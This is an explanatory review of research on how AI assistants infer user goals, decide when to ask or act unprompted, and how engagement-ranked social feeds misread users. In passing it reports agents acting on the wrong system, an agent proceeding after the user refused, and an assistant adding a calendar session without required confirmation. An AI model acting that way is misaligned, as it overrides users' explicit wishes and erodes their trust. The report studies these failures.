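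A system with a better model of the user's beliefs can sometimes infer her goal even when she is mistaken. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a person judging code overlooks a security flaw. Her feedback alone fits several goals, but a system that knows what she believed she was seeing can identify the right one. This approach might help with cases like the bookings that simulated users approved of because they couldn't see that they had failed. But it requires knowing exactly how the person's beliefs differ from the facts.

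Even with a perfect model, assistance games are hard to solve. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over everything an assistant might come to believe takes too much computation to do while it is helping someone. The paper gives an exact method for a narrower class of problems, in which a single step can resolve the assistant's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who learn over repeated rounds. Its efficient algorithms come close to guaranteeing 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn, and under a standard assumption in computer science no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. Earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with about 10^400, so approximate solutions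 can work on problems much larger than toy examples.

### Whether language-model assistants ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison between asking and acting to language-model assistants. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model generate several guesses about what the user means and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates answers the user might give to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its action. It asks the question only if this improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

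One test involved cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. When REVOIR had examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, leaving over 40% unmet. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, so asking more questions did not necessarily lead to better results.

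A second test used ambiguous factual questions. When REVOIR could not count on users to correct wrong answers, methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, a version of REVOIR on a smaller model asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections, as in the third row of the runner's table.

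Language models played all the users in these tests, and real people may answer less clearly or lose patience sooner. REVOIR also relies on a proxy, a language model's estimate of how well an action would serve each possible goal.

Without such a procedure, assistants often fail to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions when given more time to think, apparently because they spent the time composing an answer. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when the models were simply given the questions to answer, even those that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous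 ones.

Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers, so models learn not to express uncertainty. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because many of the models also labeled clear questions ambiguous, and they were instructed to answer. A wrong guess about trivia does little harm, so answering first and waiting for a correction may often be reasonable.

Misreading a user's goal matters more when an assistant does things for them, and models differ widely in how often they ask about missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so late. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through the work.

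*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used coding-agent set-ups on incomplete instructions for maintaining software systems. When an instruction left unclear which system it referred to, the agents often acted on the wrong one. Hints about how far the damage could spread only weakly affected what they did. In the runner's example, by contrast, there was much more reason to ask once a wrong day would spoil a family party.

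Training can improve a model's judgment about when and what to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading models solved programming and database tasks well when they had all the details, but recovered only a fraction of that performance when they had to decide whether to ask for them. Some held wrong beliefs without noticing that information was missing, while others noticed but still made the error, or asked questions too broad to help. After training with a reward for asking well, a 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over from one type of task to the other. This training needs tasks where someone already knows what information is missing, which is easier to arrange for database queries than for personal goals, such as what a runner wants from her mornings.

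## When an assistant should act without being asked

An anticipatory assistant often has no instruction, so unlike an agent with an incomplete one, it has to infer whether the user has a need as well as what the need is. Doing nothing is also a choice. If the railway cancels the runner's train on race day and her assistant doesn't tell her, she may miss the start.

An assistant can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a need. Speaking up more often usually means it misses fewer needs but raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on how much each error harms the user.

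### A threshold for acting

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the standard rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Let *p* be the probability that the user has the need the assistant would act on. Let *B*, the benefit of a hit, be how much better off she is if the assistant acts on a real need than if it stays silent. Let *C*, the harm of a false alarm, be how much worse off she is if it acts when she has no need.

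expected gain from acting = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

The gain is positive when *p* × (*B* + *C*) is greater than *C*, so the assistant should act when *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose rain is forecast for this evening, and the assistant could offer to move the runner's session to lunchtime. She gains 4 from the offer if she needs it and loses 1 if she doesn't, so the assistant should make the offer when the probability that she needs it is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. At that threshold, the assistant makes an average of four useless offers for every useful one, and the gain from the useful offer equals the combined loss from the other four. An offer can therefore be worth making even when the user will probably dismiss it.

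Horvitz also included a middle option, where the system asks the user before acting. Suppose moving a runner's session without asking has a value of 5 if she needs it moved, because it saves her a tap, and −10 if she doesn't, because she has arranged to run with a friend.

| Action | She needs the change | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Offer to move the session | 4 | −1 |
| Move it without asking | 5 | −10 |

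Silence is best when the probability is below 0.2, offering to move the session is best between 0.2 and 0.9, and moving it without asking is best above 0.9. If the assistant had no way to make an offer, moving the session would be better than silence at any probability above 0.67. Having an easy way to check with the user therefore raises the confidence an assistant should have before it acts alone. This resembles the choice between guessing and asking in an assistance game, except that the runner has requested nothing, so even asking can be a false alarm.

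### Costs that the log leaves out

The log is the easiest place for a provider to get *B* and *C*. It contains the tap with which the runner dismissed the offer, and if the provider counts only that tap, it will set *C* at 1. But perhaps the buzz interrupted her during difficult work, and she needed ten minutes to find her place again. If *C* should really be 6, the right threshold is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6.

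| Probability of a need | Gain per offer, counting only the tap | Real gain per offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 1 |

Every offer the assistant makes at a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 is a mistake, but the provider's metric records it as a gain. After a hundred offers at 0.5, the metric has risen by 150 and the runner is worse off by 100. Predicting *p* more accurately would not help, because the metric uses the wrong cost for an unwanted offer.

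The harm from a missed or needless suggestion also depends on the moment. In November 2026 Google announced unprompted suggestions for drivers, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Android Auto* (2026). If a friend texts to ask where to meet for Pilates, the assistant finds the address in a confirmation email and shows it as a button on the car's display. Even a glance at that button carries some risk on a motorway, though it would be easy to ignore at a desk. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use fixed penalties for missed help and false alarms in their own version of the rule, but they acknowledge that missed help does more harm near a deadline and that a false alarm does less once the user is visibly stuck.

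Some of the harm from unrequested actions may fall on people other than the user. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes a man in Bengaluru who asked an assistant to book a courier. The delivery worker then begged him to stop the AI from calling every minute. The man had requested the booking but not the calls, and the worker's lost time would not appear in any measure of user satisfaction.

Missed needs are even harder to count. When the assistant stays silent, the runner has nothing to accept or dismiss, so the log contains only responses to offers the assistant made. Fu and colleagues partly correct for this by giving more weight to responses to offers that the assistant rarely makes. If the assistant makes a certain kind of offer at one in ten suitable moments, each response to that kind of offer counts ten times. The correction can't recover anything about offers the assistant never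 makes.

### The Office Assistant

Microsoft tried to infer users' needs well before language models existed, with a research prototype called Lumiere that Horvitz, Jack Breese and colleagues described in 1998. Lumiere used a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, to infer what a person was trying to do in a program such as Excel and whether they wanted help. It treated long pauses and menus closed without a selection as signs of trouble.

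The work contributed to Office 97's Office Assistant, whose best-known character was Clippy, an animated paper clip. Bhargava (2026), in *Welcome to the AI Assistant War*, remembers Clippy as "pretty universally hated for popping up unwanted in every situation". Bhargava writes about marketing and gives no survey data, but Clippy's reputation is well known.

Clippy did not use Horvitz's rule, so its failure is not evidence against the rule. According to the 1998 paper, Microsoft left out the part of the prototype that weighed the expected benefit of offering help unasked. Clippy also kept no lasting profile of the user, so it couldn't learn that someone who had written many letters didn't need advice on writing another. It is unknown whether the full prototype would have been more popular.

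### Accepted offers that nobody needed

To estimate *p*, a provider needs to know which past offers were hits. Acceptance is the obvious proxy but an imperfect one, because people also accept things they don't need.

Sometimes users accept a feature by default. Selland (2026), in *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, describes a chirpy voice coach that started talking to him at the gym. He had apparently agreed to it while clicking through the set-up screens of a software update. He spent several workouts looking for the off switch, then found that he had to turn the coach off separately for each type of exercise. Until he did, a log would have recorded him as having accepted and kept the feature.

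Experiments have found that defaults have a large effect on people's choices. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. When consent was the default, 82% agreed, compared with 42% when refusal was the default, although changing the answer took a single click.

Effort matters for the same reason. Suppose an assistant makes the runner 100 offers to add something to her calendar. She accepts the 30 she needs, and also accepts 40 she doesn't need because accepting takes one tap and declining takes three. An assistant that equates acceptance with need will estimate *p* at 0.7, above the threshold of 0.6, and keep making offers. The true figure is 0.3. The assistant would calculate that the offers were worth 70 × 4 − 30 × 6 = 100 to her, but their true value was 30 × 4 − 70 × 6 = −300.

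A suggestion can also change the answer it is supposed to predict. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Participants whose writing assistant favored one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. A provider that counted accepted suggestions would have concluded that the assistant had predicted their opinions well.

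The public figures for the newest assistants are even weaker evidence of whether users welcome their offers. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* reports that people downloaded Meta's Muse more than 10 million times in a little over a month. It also reports a start-up's claim that about half of those who sign up to Instinct, its text-message assistant, still use it weekly after the first month. People may well return for the errands they request and ignore everything the assistant offers unprompted.

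### Estimating need and acceptance separately

Fu and colleagues estimate two probabilities, *n* that the user needs help and *a* that she would accept it. If the assistant speaks, it pays *C* when she would refuse, which costs (1 − *a*) × *C* on average. If it stays silent, it pays the cost of a missed need, *M*, when she needs help and would have accepted it, which costs *n* × *a* × *M*. Speaking is at least as good when:

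*a* ≥ *C*/(*C* + *n* × *M*)

When the need is certain (*n* = 1), this is Horvitz's threshold, applied to the probability of acceptance instead of the probability of need. For *C* = 1 and *M* = 4, the threshold is 0.2 if the need is certain, 0.33 if it is as likely as not, and 0.71 if *n* is 0.1. The formula still gives no penalty to an offer the runner accepts without needing it, because *C* applies only when she refuses.

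The researchers tested the method on ProactiveBench, a set of recorded event streams from coding, writing and daily life, with 233 clips held back for testing. At each step a system could offer help or stay silent. Three language models voted on whether the user needed help and would accept it. Their verdicts matched those of seven volunteers on 89% of 229 sampled events.

| System | Needs it caught | Share of its offers that were false alarms |
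|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 64.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 73.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after PRISM training | 98.9% | 22.94% |

Baseline false-alarm rates exceed 50% only for the older general models and two earlier systems built for proactive help, although Fu and colleagues write that the baselines consistently exceed that level. The untrained version of their own model was already below 27%. Training cut its false alarms by less than four points and had a larger effect on missed needs, since the model stopped missing a quarter of them.

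One variant of the trained model used only its estimate of whether the user would accept help, not whether the user needed it. The paper reports that 62.5% of this variant's offers were false alarms. The precision it reports for the same variant implies 54%, but either figure is more than twice the rate when the model used both estimates. The researchers explain that people often accept help that is useful but badly timed. No actual users accepted anything in this test, so the result shows how much the judges' two verdicts differed, not how people behave.

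The rule also depends on calibration, meaning that the user has a need in about 30% of the cases where the model gives a probability of 0.3. The untrained model did worse when the researchers applied cost-based thresholds to its raw probabilities than when they used a plain cut-off of 0.5. The threshold based only on the two costs caught 39% of needs, against 92% for the plain cut-off.

These rates are shares of the offers a system made, and they depend on how often users need something. A detector might catch 90% of needs and give false alarms at 10% of other moments. If the runner has a need at 500 of 1,000 moments, it makes 450 useful offers and 50 useless ones, a false-alarm share of 10%. If she has a need at only 50 of them, it makes 45 useful offers and 95 useless ones, a share of 68%. An ordinary day is probably closer to the second case, so an assistant that scores well on clips full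 of needs may score worse when it runs all day.

### Too forward or too timid

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on an emulated Android phone. In 64 of the tasks, the agent received no instruction. It saw the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past actions, then had to act, ask or do nothing. A language model played the user and could refuse. The same trigger called for different behaviour with different users. For example, only some users routinely ordered coffee when they arrived at the office in the morning.

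Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, succeeding in 84% of the easier tasks and 53% of the harder ones. Of its failures, 60% were unwarranted actions, 20% were missed needs, 15% were mistakes in operating the phone, and 5% were cases where it went ahead after the user had said no. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents are more likely to act unnecessarily than to miss an opportunity. But the success rates imply only about 20 failures, so this conclusion rests on roughly twelve unwarranted actions and four missed needs by a single model. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, tested on the same tasks, had the opposite fault. It stayed silent in 74% of the cases that called for silence but acted in only 32% of those that called for action.

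*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents often failed to act when they should have. The study ran nine language models through ten simulated stories, each lasting seven to ten days, with users who differed in how much they wanted to delegate. When the user wanted the agent to carry out a task itself, the agents made no valid attempt in 77% of cases. That average includes some very small models, but Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the nine, still made no valid attempt 46% of the time.

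The agents were also poor at deferring work. They identified the urgent task in 44% of cases but explicitly deferred the competing one in only 11%. An assistant that can't postpone its offers must either interrupt the user or miss the need, though it could often have prepared the work and shown it later.

### Recorded days and real interruptions

In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that watches the wearer's surroundings and offers information such as bus times and price comparisons without being asked. Twenty people recorded 92 hours of their days in five cities. They watched the recordings and marked the periods when they would have welcomed help, which lasted 2.8 minutes on average. The assistant's rate of false detections was up to 20.5% lower than that of the systems it was compared with.

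In some of its remaining errors, the assistant recognised the scene correctly but misjudged the person. It compared prices for someone who wanted comparisons only for expensive items, and gave bus times at stops the wearer hardly ever used. Blurred images caused other errors. Spoken feedback, such as a remark that the wearer didn't care about the bus at that stop, reduced false detections by 5.8%.

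Yang and colleagues suspect that some of the false detections weren't errors. A participant might not mark a long spell of sitting as a moment for help, but still find a reminder to stand up acceptable when she sees it. Her acceptance doesn't show whether she had overlooked a real need or was just agreeing with a sensible suggestion.

A standard score may be a poor measure of interruptions. When the researchers removed the component that holds back repeated or badly timed messages, the number of reminders nearly doubled, but the F1 score, which combines the share of needs caught with the share of offers that were right, hardly changed.

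The same 20 people later rated the assistance, and 85% were satisfied and willing to use the system. They disliked it when rival systems asked whether they needed help, and preferred to get the arrival time or the discount straight away. Asking whether someone wants a small piece of information can interrupt them as much as giving it. But the participants were judging help generated from recorded situations, which couldn't interrupt a real conversation or train of thought, so the ratings probably understate *C*.

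### Timing and trust

Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals who used language models at least four days a week to imagine being the user in a series of scenarios. When the assistant offered correct work that competed with what they were doing, for instance by using the same computer, they accepted 26.7% of the time. When it did the work while they were away, they accepted 97.8% of the time, even though they would have to correct the result the next morning. Even when doing the work immediately would take only ten minutes of their attention and endanger no deadline, 64.4% preferred to have it later.

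Acceptance in these scenarios therefore depended heavily on timing. A provider that saw only the refusals might conclude that people didn't want the help.

The same participants read week-long histories in which the assistant always did the work correctly but sometimes ignored how the user wanted it done. In one, the user had asked the assistant to get her confirmation before adding any review session for her language class. It did so on the second day, but on the fourth it added a session in a free slot without asking and told her afterwards. Average trust, on a five-point scale, fell by 1.86 points after the assistant switched from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by 1.27 after it switched back. In the history where the assistant respected the user's wishes, then ignored them, then respected them again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants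 rated the final action as appropriate.

Horvitz's formula leaves this out when it is applied to one offer at a time. If a false alarm makes the runner ignore the next few useful offers, their lost value belongs in *C*. Suppose each of her next three useful offers would have been worth 4, and the false alarm makes her 25% less likely to look at each one. That adds 3 to the cost of the false alarm. If the cost was 1 before, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Measuring the effect in practice would take a long study of people living with an assistant, and these participants read about one for less than an hour.

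### ChatGPT Pulse

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (September 2025) announced a set of cards that ChatGPT would research overnight and deliver each morning, at first to Pro subscribers on their phones. ChatGPT chose the topics from the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and from Gmail and Google Calendar if the user connected them. Because the cards arrived once a day, Pulse mostly had to predict what the user would need and rarely had to decide whether to interrupt.

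Users could correct Pulse with a thumbs up or down, comment on a card, or tap "curate" to request something for the next day. They could also see and delete their past feedback. OpenAI wrote that Pulse was meant to help people, not keep them scrolling, and cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved them or asked a follow-up question. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* still introduced it as "a new feed to scroll".

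OpenAI warned that some of Pulse's suggestions would be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user had already finished. An assistant that relies on chat history can easily make this error, because people ask many questions while working on a project but seldom return to say they have finished it. OpenAI had also tested Pulse with college students, and reported that many began to find it useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see.

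OpenAI had planned to extend Pulse to Plus subscribers and eventually to everyone, but only Pro users had it when the company announced its retirement on 17 June 2026 (date from Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, 2026). On its help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI said that proactive features were most useful when they were personalised, led to action and let the user steer. It also cited "strong engagement with tasks" after adding scheduled tasks to Pulse, and it moved daily briefings to that feature.

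This doesn't settle whether anticipation works, because OpenAI published no figures on how many people used Pulse, how often its cards missed what users wanted or what the nightly research cost. Users may have disliked Pulse, or liked it too little to justify the computing. The reason OpenAI gave is partly about engagement, which can't show whether tasks served people better than cards. OpenAI also hadn't given up on anticipation, since it launched its dots a few months later.

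Pulse's scheduled replacement still requires ChatGPT to infer what belongs in a briefing. OpenAI proposed that former users ask for daily suggestions, based on their chats and emails, that they "might find useful or interesting". The user now decides whether and when to get a briefing, but ChatGPT selects the contents and could still include tips for the finished shed.

### Needs that past data cannot express

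One objection to anticipation is that an assistant can offer only what its data can represent. It learns from what people did, said and accepted, so it may be good at guessing the next step in a routine but useless to someone who wants to leave that routine. On this view, an assistant that handles more and more of a person's day will tend to keep her in the habits already in its data.

The claim is too strong if taken literally. An assistant also draws on what other people know, and can connect it with a user's records in ways the user wouldn't have thought of. One of OpenAI's student testers had been planning his time off in Taiwan, and Pulse told him about train bookings that he said he would never have looked up. Mint describes a user whose assistant spotted a tax notice in his email, worked out that he hadn't dealt with it, asked for his login details and resolved it. OpenAI argues that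 people who have to ask are limited to what they know to ask for.

In each of these examples, though, the goal was already in the data. The student had been discussing his trip, and the tax notice was in the inbox. The assistant found a new way to reach an existing goal, which is also the kind of anticipation best supported by evidence. A new goal is much harder to infer. Suppose the runner has begun to wonder, without telling anyone, whether she would rather spend her evenings singing in a choir. Her log is full of running, so the assistant might put the probability that she wants to hear about choirs at 0.02, no higher than it would for a stranger.

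The threshold then works against her, because at 0.02 the assistant should say nothing, and its silence brings in no evidence that could raise the estimate. A provider could let it make an occasional unlikely offer to learn more, but below the threshold of 0.2 most such offers would be false alarms, and it would have hundreds of possible hobbies to try. Asking her now and then whether anything has changed would take one interruption and cover all of them, though she would have to be ready to tell the assistant.

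## What studies of deployed feeds have found

Nothing in the runner's log would have led her assistant to mention choirs. A social feed usually has more data about her, because she likes, replies and scrolls every day, but its log doesn't record whether she was glad to see the posts she reacted to. If the feed has misread her, training its ranking on her behaviour will lead it to show her posts that she rates as unwanted.

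To show that a feed has misread a user, researchers need her opinion of each post, a record of what she would have seen under another ranking, and some evidence of which actions moved the posts up. Suppose she writes an angry reply to a councillor who wants to ban runners from the riverside path, and her feed then fills with his posts. She may say she doesn't want them, but if she follows him, a feed with no ranking would show them too. Or she may want them, so that she knows when the council votes.

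Platforms can collect all of this. They keep the logs, they can give a random group of users a different ranking, and many already ask users about individual posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, write that platforms "hold sole power" to study the effects of feed ranking, although their experiment worked around this with a tool that reorders participants' feeds on X. Most outside researchers ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies posts from their feeds. Their samples are small and limited to people willing to install the extension, and the platform may change its ranking during the study without telling anyone.

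### Twitter in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) came close to running the full test in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of 806 American Twitter users. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis, and collected the data between 11 and 27 February 2023.

Each participant installed an extension that copied the first ten tweets from her usual timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The extension covered the page while it worked so she couldn't read them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts she followed. She then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether she wanted to be shown tweets like it. If she considered a tweet political, she also reported whether its author was hostile to the other political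 side (the out-group) and how it made her feel about both sides.

Every participant judged tweets from both timelines, so differences between people cannot explain the results. The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones on each measure, in standard deviations (SD) of that measure in the chronological timeline.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
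| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about her own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% expressed hostility to an out-group, compared with 38%. Readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about, although the researchers had expected the algorithm to leave them happier and less angry, since happy users seemed more likely to come back.

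The last two rows are the most relevant to misreading. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one, so by that measure they preferred it. But when asked, they wanted its tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. The engagement ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, from retweeting to lingering for two minutes, while the chronological ranking predicted nothing about the reader. The engagement ranking still did worse on political tweets, which were also where it stirred up the most anger.

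The overall result still favours the algorithm. It probably did worse with politics than with sport, jokes and friends' news, and it may have worked well for users who mostly read those.

Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey. They also had to consider each tweet in turn, whereas a person scrolling normally can skip most. The findings apply to the ranking of early 2023, which the company, now called X, has since changed.

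### Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third timeline for each participant. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets in a participant's survey 1 if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't want them. The timeline kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. This part of the study was exploratory, so the researchers had made no prediction about its results.

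The new timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one, and more happiness. However, partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets by the reader's political opponents were removed. Hostility fell because attacks on the reader's own side were removed, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the timelines.

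Ranking by stated preference may therefore show people more of what they already believe. But in the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, users favoured their own race less in their stated preferences than in their interactions. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, not only in quick reactions. If so, a survey will record that preference as accurately as clicks do.

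The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. Suppose a participant says she wants to see 14 of her 20 tweets. Any ten of those 14 satisfy her stated wishes equally well, so the ranking can choose ten and leave out the four most hostile. This version greatly reduced hostility and did not increase readers' exposure to their own side.

Both versions could choose from only 20 tweets, about half of which had already been selected for engagement. A platform could search many more posts for polite ones by the other side, but it would have to predict most of the survey answers, which the researchers already had.

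### Values on X

People's wishes about single tweets may be less stable than their broader values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared users' broader values with what X's ranking promoted. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered questions that measured how important 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, security and protecting nature, were to them. An extension copied their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they followed.

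A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how strongly each value predicted that the algorithm would promote a post from a followed account to the For You feed. The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and nature.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between her values and the values the algorithm promoted. A correlation of 1 means the two lists are in the same order, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was −0.150, compared with +0.302 for posts from the accounts people followed, before any ranking. People had mostly chosen accounts that fitted their values, but the algorithm's selection from those accounts leaned slightly the other way.

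An example shows how weak a correlation of this size is. Suppose the runner ranks five values in the order caring, nature, security, tradition and pleasure, and a feed promotes them in the order nature, pleasure, tradition, caring and security. The correlation is −0.2, slightly stronger than the average in the study. The feed puts her top value fourth but her second value first, so it matches her priorities poorly without reversing them.

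The paper's amplification figures describe the whole sample, so each person's values were apparently compared with what the algorithm promoted in general, not with what it promoted to that person. An algorithm that treated everyone alike could produce a negative average correlation if it favoured values that most people rank low. The correlation therefore can't show that the algorithm had learned something false about any particular user.

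People may also value something without wanting to read about it. The runner may care deeply about nature but not want to see pictures of oil-covered birds. Milli and colleagues asked about the posts themselves, so their evidence on unwanted posts is more direct, although their study is older and covers an earlier version of the ranking.

### Why replies may mislead the ranking

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what participants did during the 24 hours after the extension copied their feeds. The values in posts that people liked or reposted generally agreed with their own, but this was not true of the posts they replied to.

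| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Like | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | +0.056 |

People may reply to a post to argue with it, but an engagement ranking counts the reply as interest. Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, says in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms "misinterpret it all" as wanting more. The article also states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which goes beyond the paper's findings. In the paper, likes and reposts were much more common than replies and mostly matched people's values.

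Rare actions can still affect a feed's ranking if they carry a large weight. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance that the runner will like a friend's race photo and a 0.1% chance that she will reply to it. For the councillor's latest post, it predicts a 1% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. If a reply counts as 27 likes, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.027 = 0.23 and the councillor's post scores 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55. The photo would rank first only if a reply were worth fewer than ten likes. If she replies to the councillor again, the model may raise its 2% estimate for later posts.

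This loop fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues say nobody has yet tested it causally. Their engagement data are also limited. They recorded 961 actions by 149 people with labelled values, and if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the result for replies is based on about 65 actions.

Some support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest reason people saw posts designed to make them angry. He also said that X had since boosted that predictor 15-fold for friends' posts, and that this cut such material by an order of magnitude. He published no data, so outsiders can't check either claim. If he is right, the 2024 results no longer describe X's feed.

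### Democrats and Republicans

The mismatch was larger for Democrats, whose average correlation with the promoted values was −0.229, than for Republicans, at −0.041. In a preregistered replication, the figures were −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. X's ranking may therefore have conflicted with Democrats' values while being roughly neutral for Republicans.

One possible reason is that the most popular posts on X expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. Democrats would then have seen more posts they wanted to argue with, and arguing would have brought them more such posts. Epstein told 404 Media that the difference might also come from how readily each group responds to disagreement, but that he didn't want to speculate.

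An earlier study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), seems to contradict this. It reports that for 51 far-left participants, the recommender increased exposure to the far-left accounts they followed by about 22% (margin of error 5% to 43%). The amplification shrank as accounts became politically more distant from the participants. The two studies covered different periods, and the audit classified the politics of accounts, while the other study classified values in posts. Both findings could be true, since an algorithm could promote left-wing accounts to a left-wing reader and still select those accounts' angriest posts about crime.

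Participants in the 2024 study didn't seem to notice much of a mismatch between their feeds and their values, which would give them little reason to change their feed settings. Their impressions of what the algorithm promoted correlated slightly positively with their values, at +0.031 for Democrats and +0.162 for Republicans.

### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* reports that Facebook's early ranking maximised clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site. It argues from the history of Facebook's metrics that engineers have little control over the outcome, because people adapt their posts to what the ranking rewards.

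Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed consenting users' feeds on both platforms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological one. Users then spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

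Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* describes two further experiments that changed Facebook's feed. One removed reshared posts, which reduced political news and news from untrustworthy sources but increased uncivil content. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that this cut also reduced uncivil content and content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. The paper concludes that like-minded sources do not polarize users' attitudes. It also reports that most of what active American adults see on Facebook comes from like-minded friends, pages and groups, while only a small proportion is explicitly about politics or news.

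These results are a serious objection to the view that engagement ranking by itself makes people more extreme. The ranked feeds also contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological ones. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* similarly found little effect from slanted recommendations in experiments on YouTube.

Measures of political attitudes don't show whether the usual ranking gave people what they wanted, because someone can see dozens of unwanted posts without changing her mind about politics. Time on the platform doesn't show this either, because people may stay longer on a feed that serves them better or on one that is harder to stop using.

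### Switching the ranking on and off

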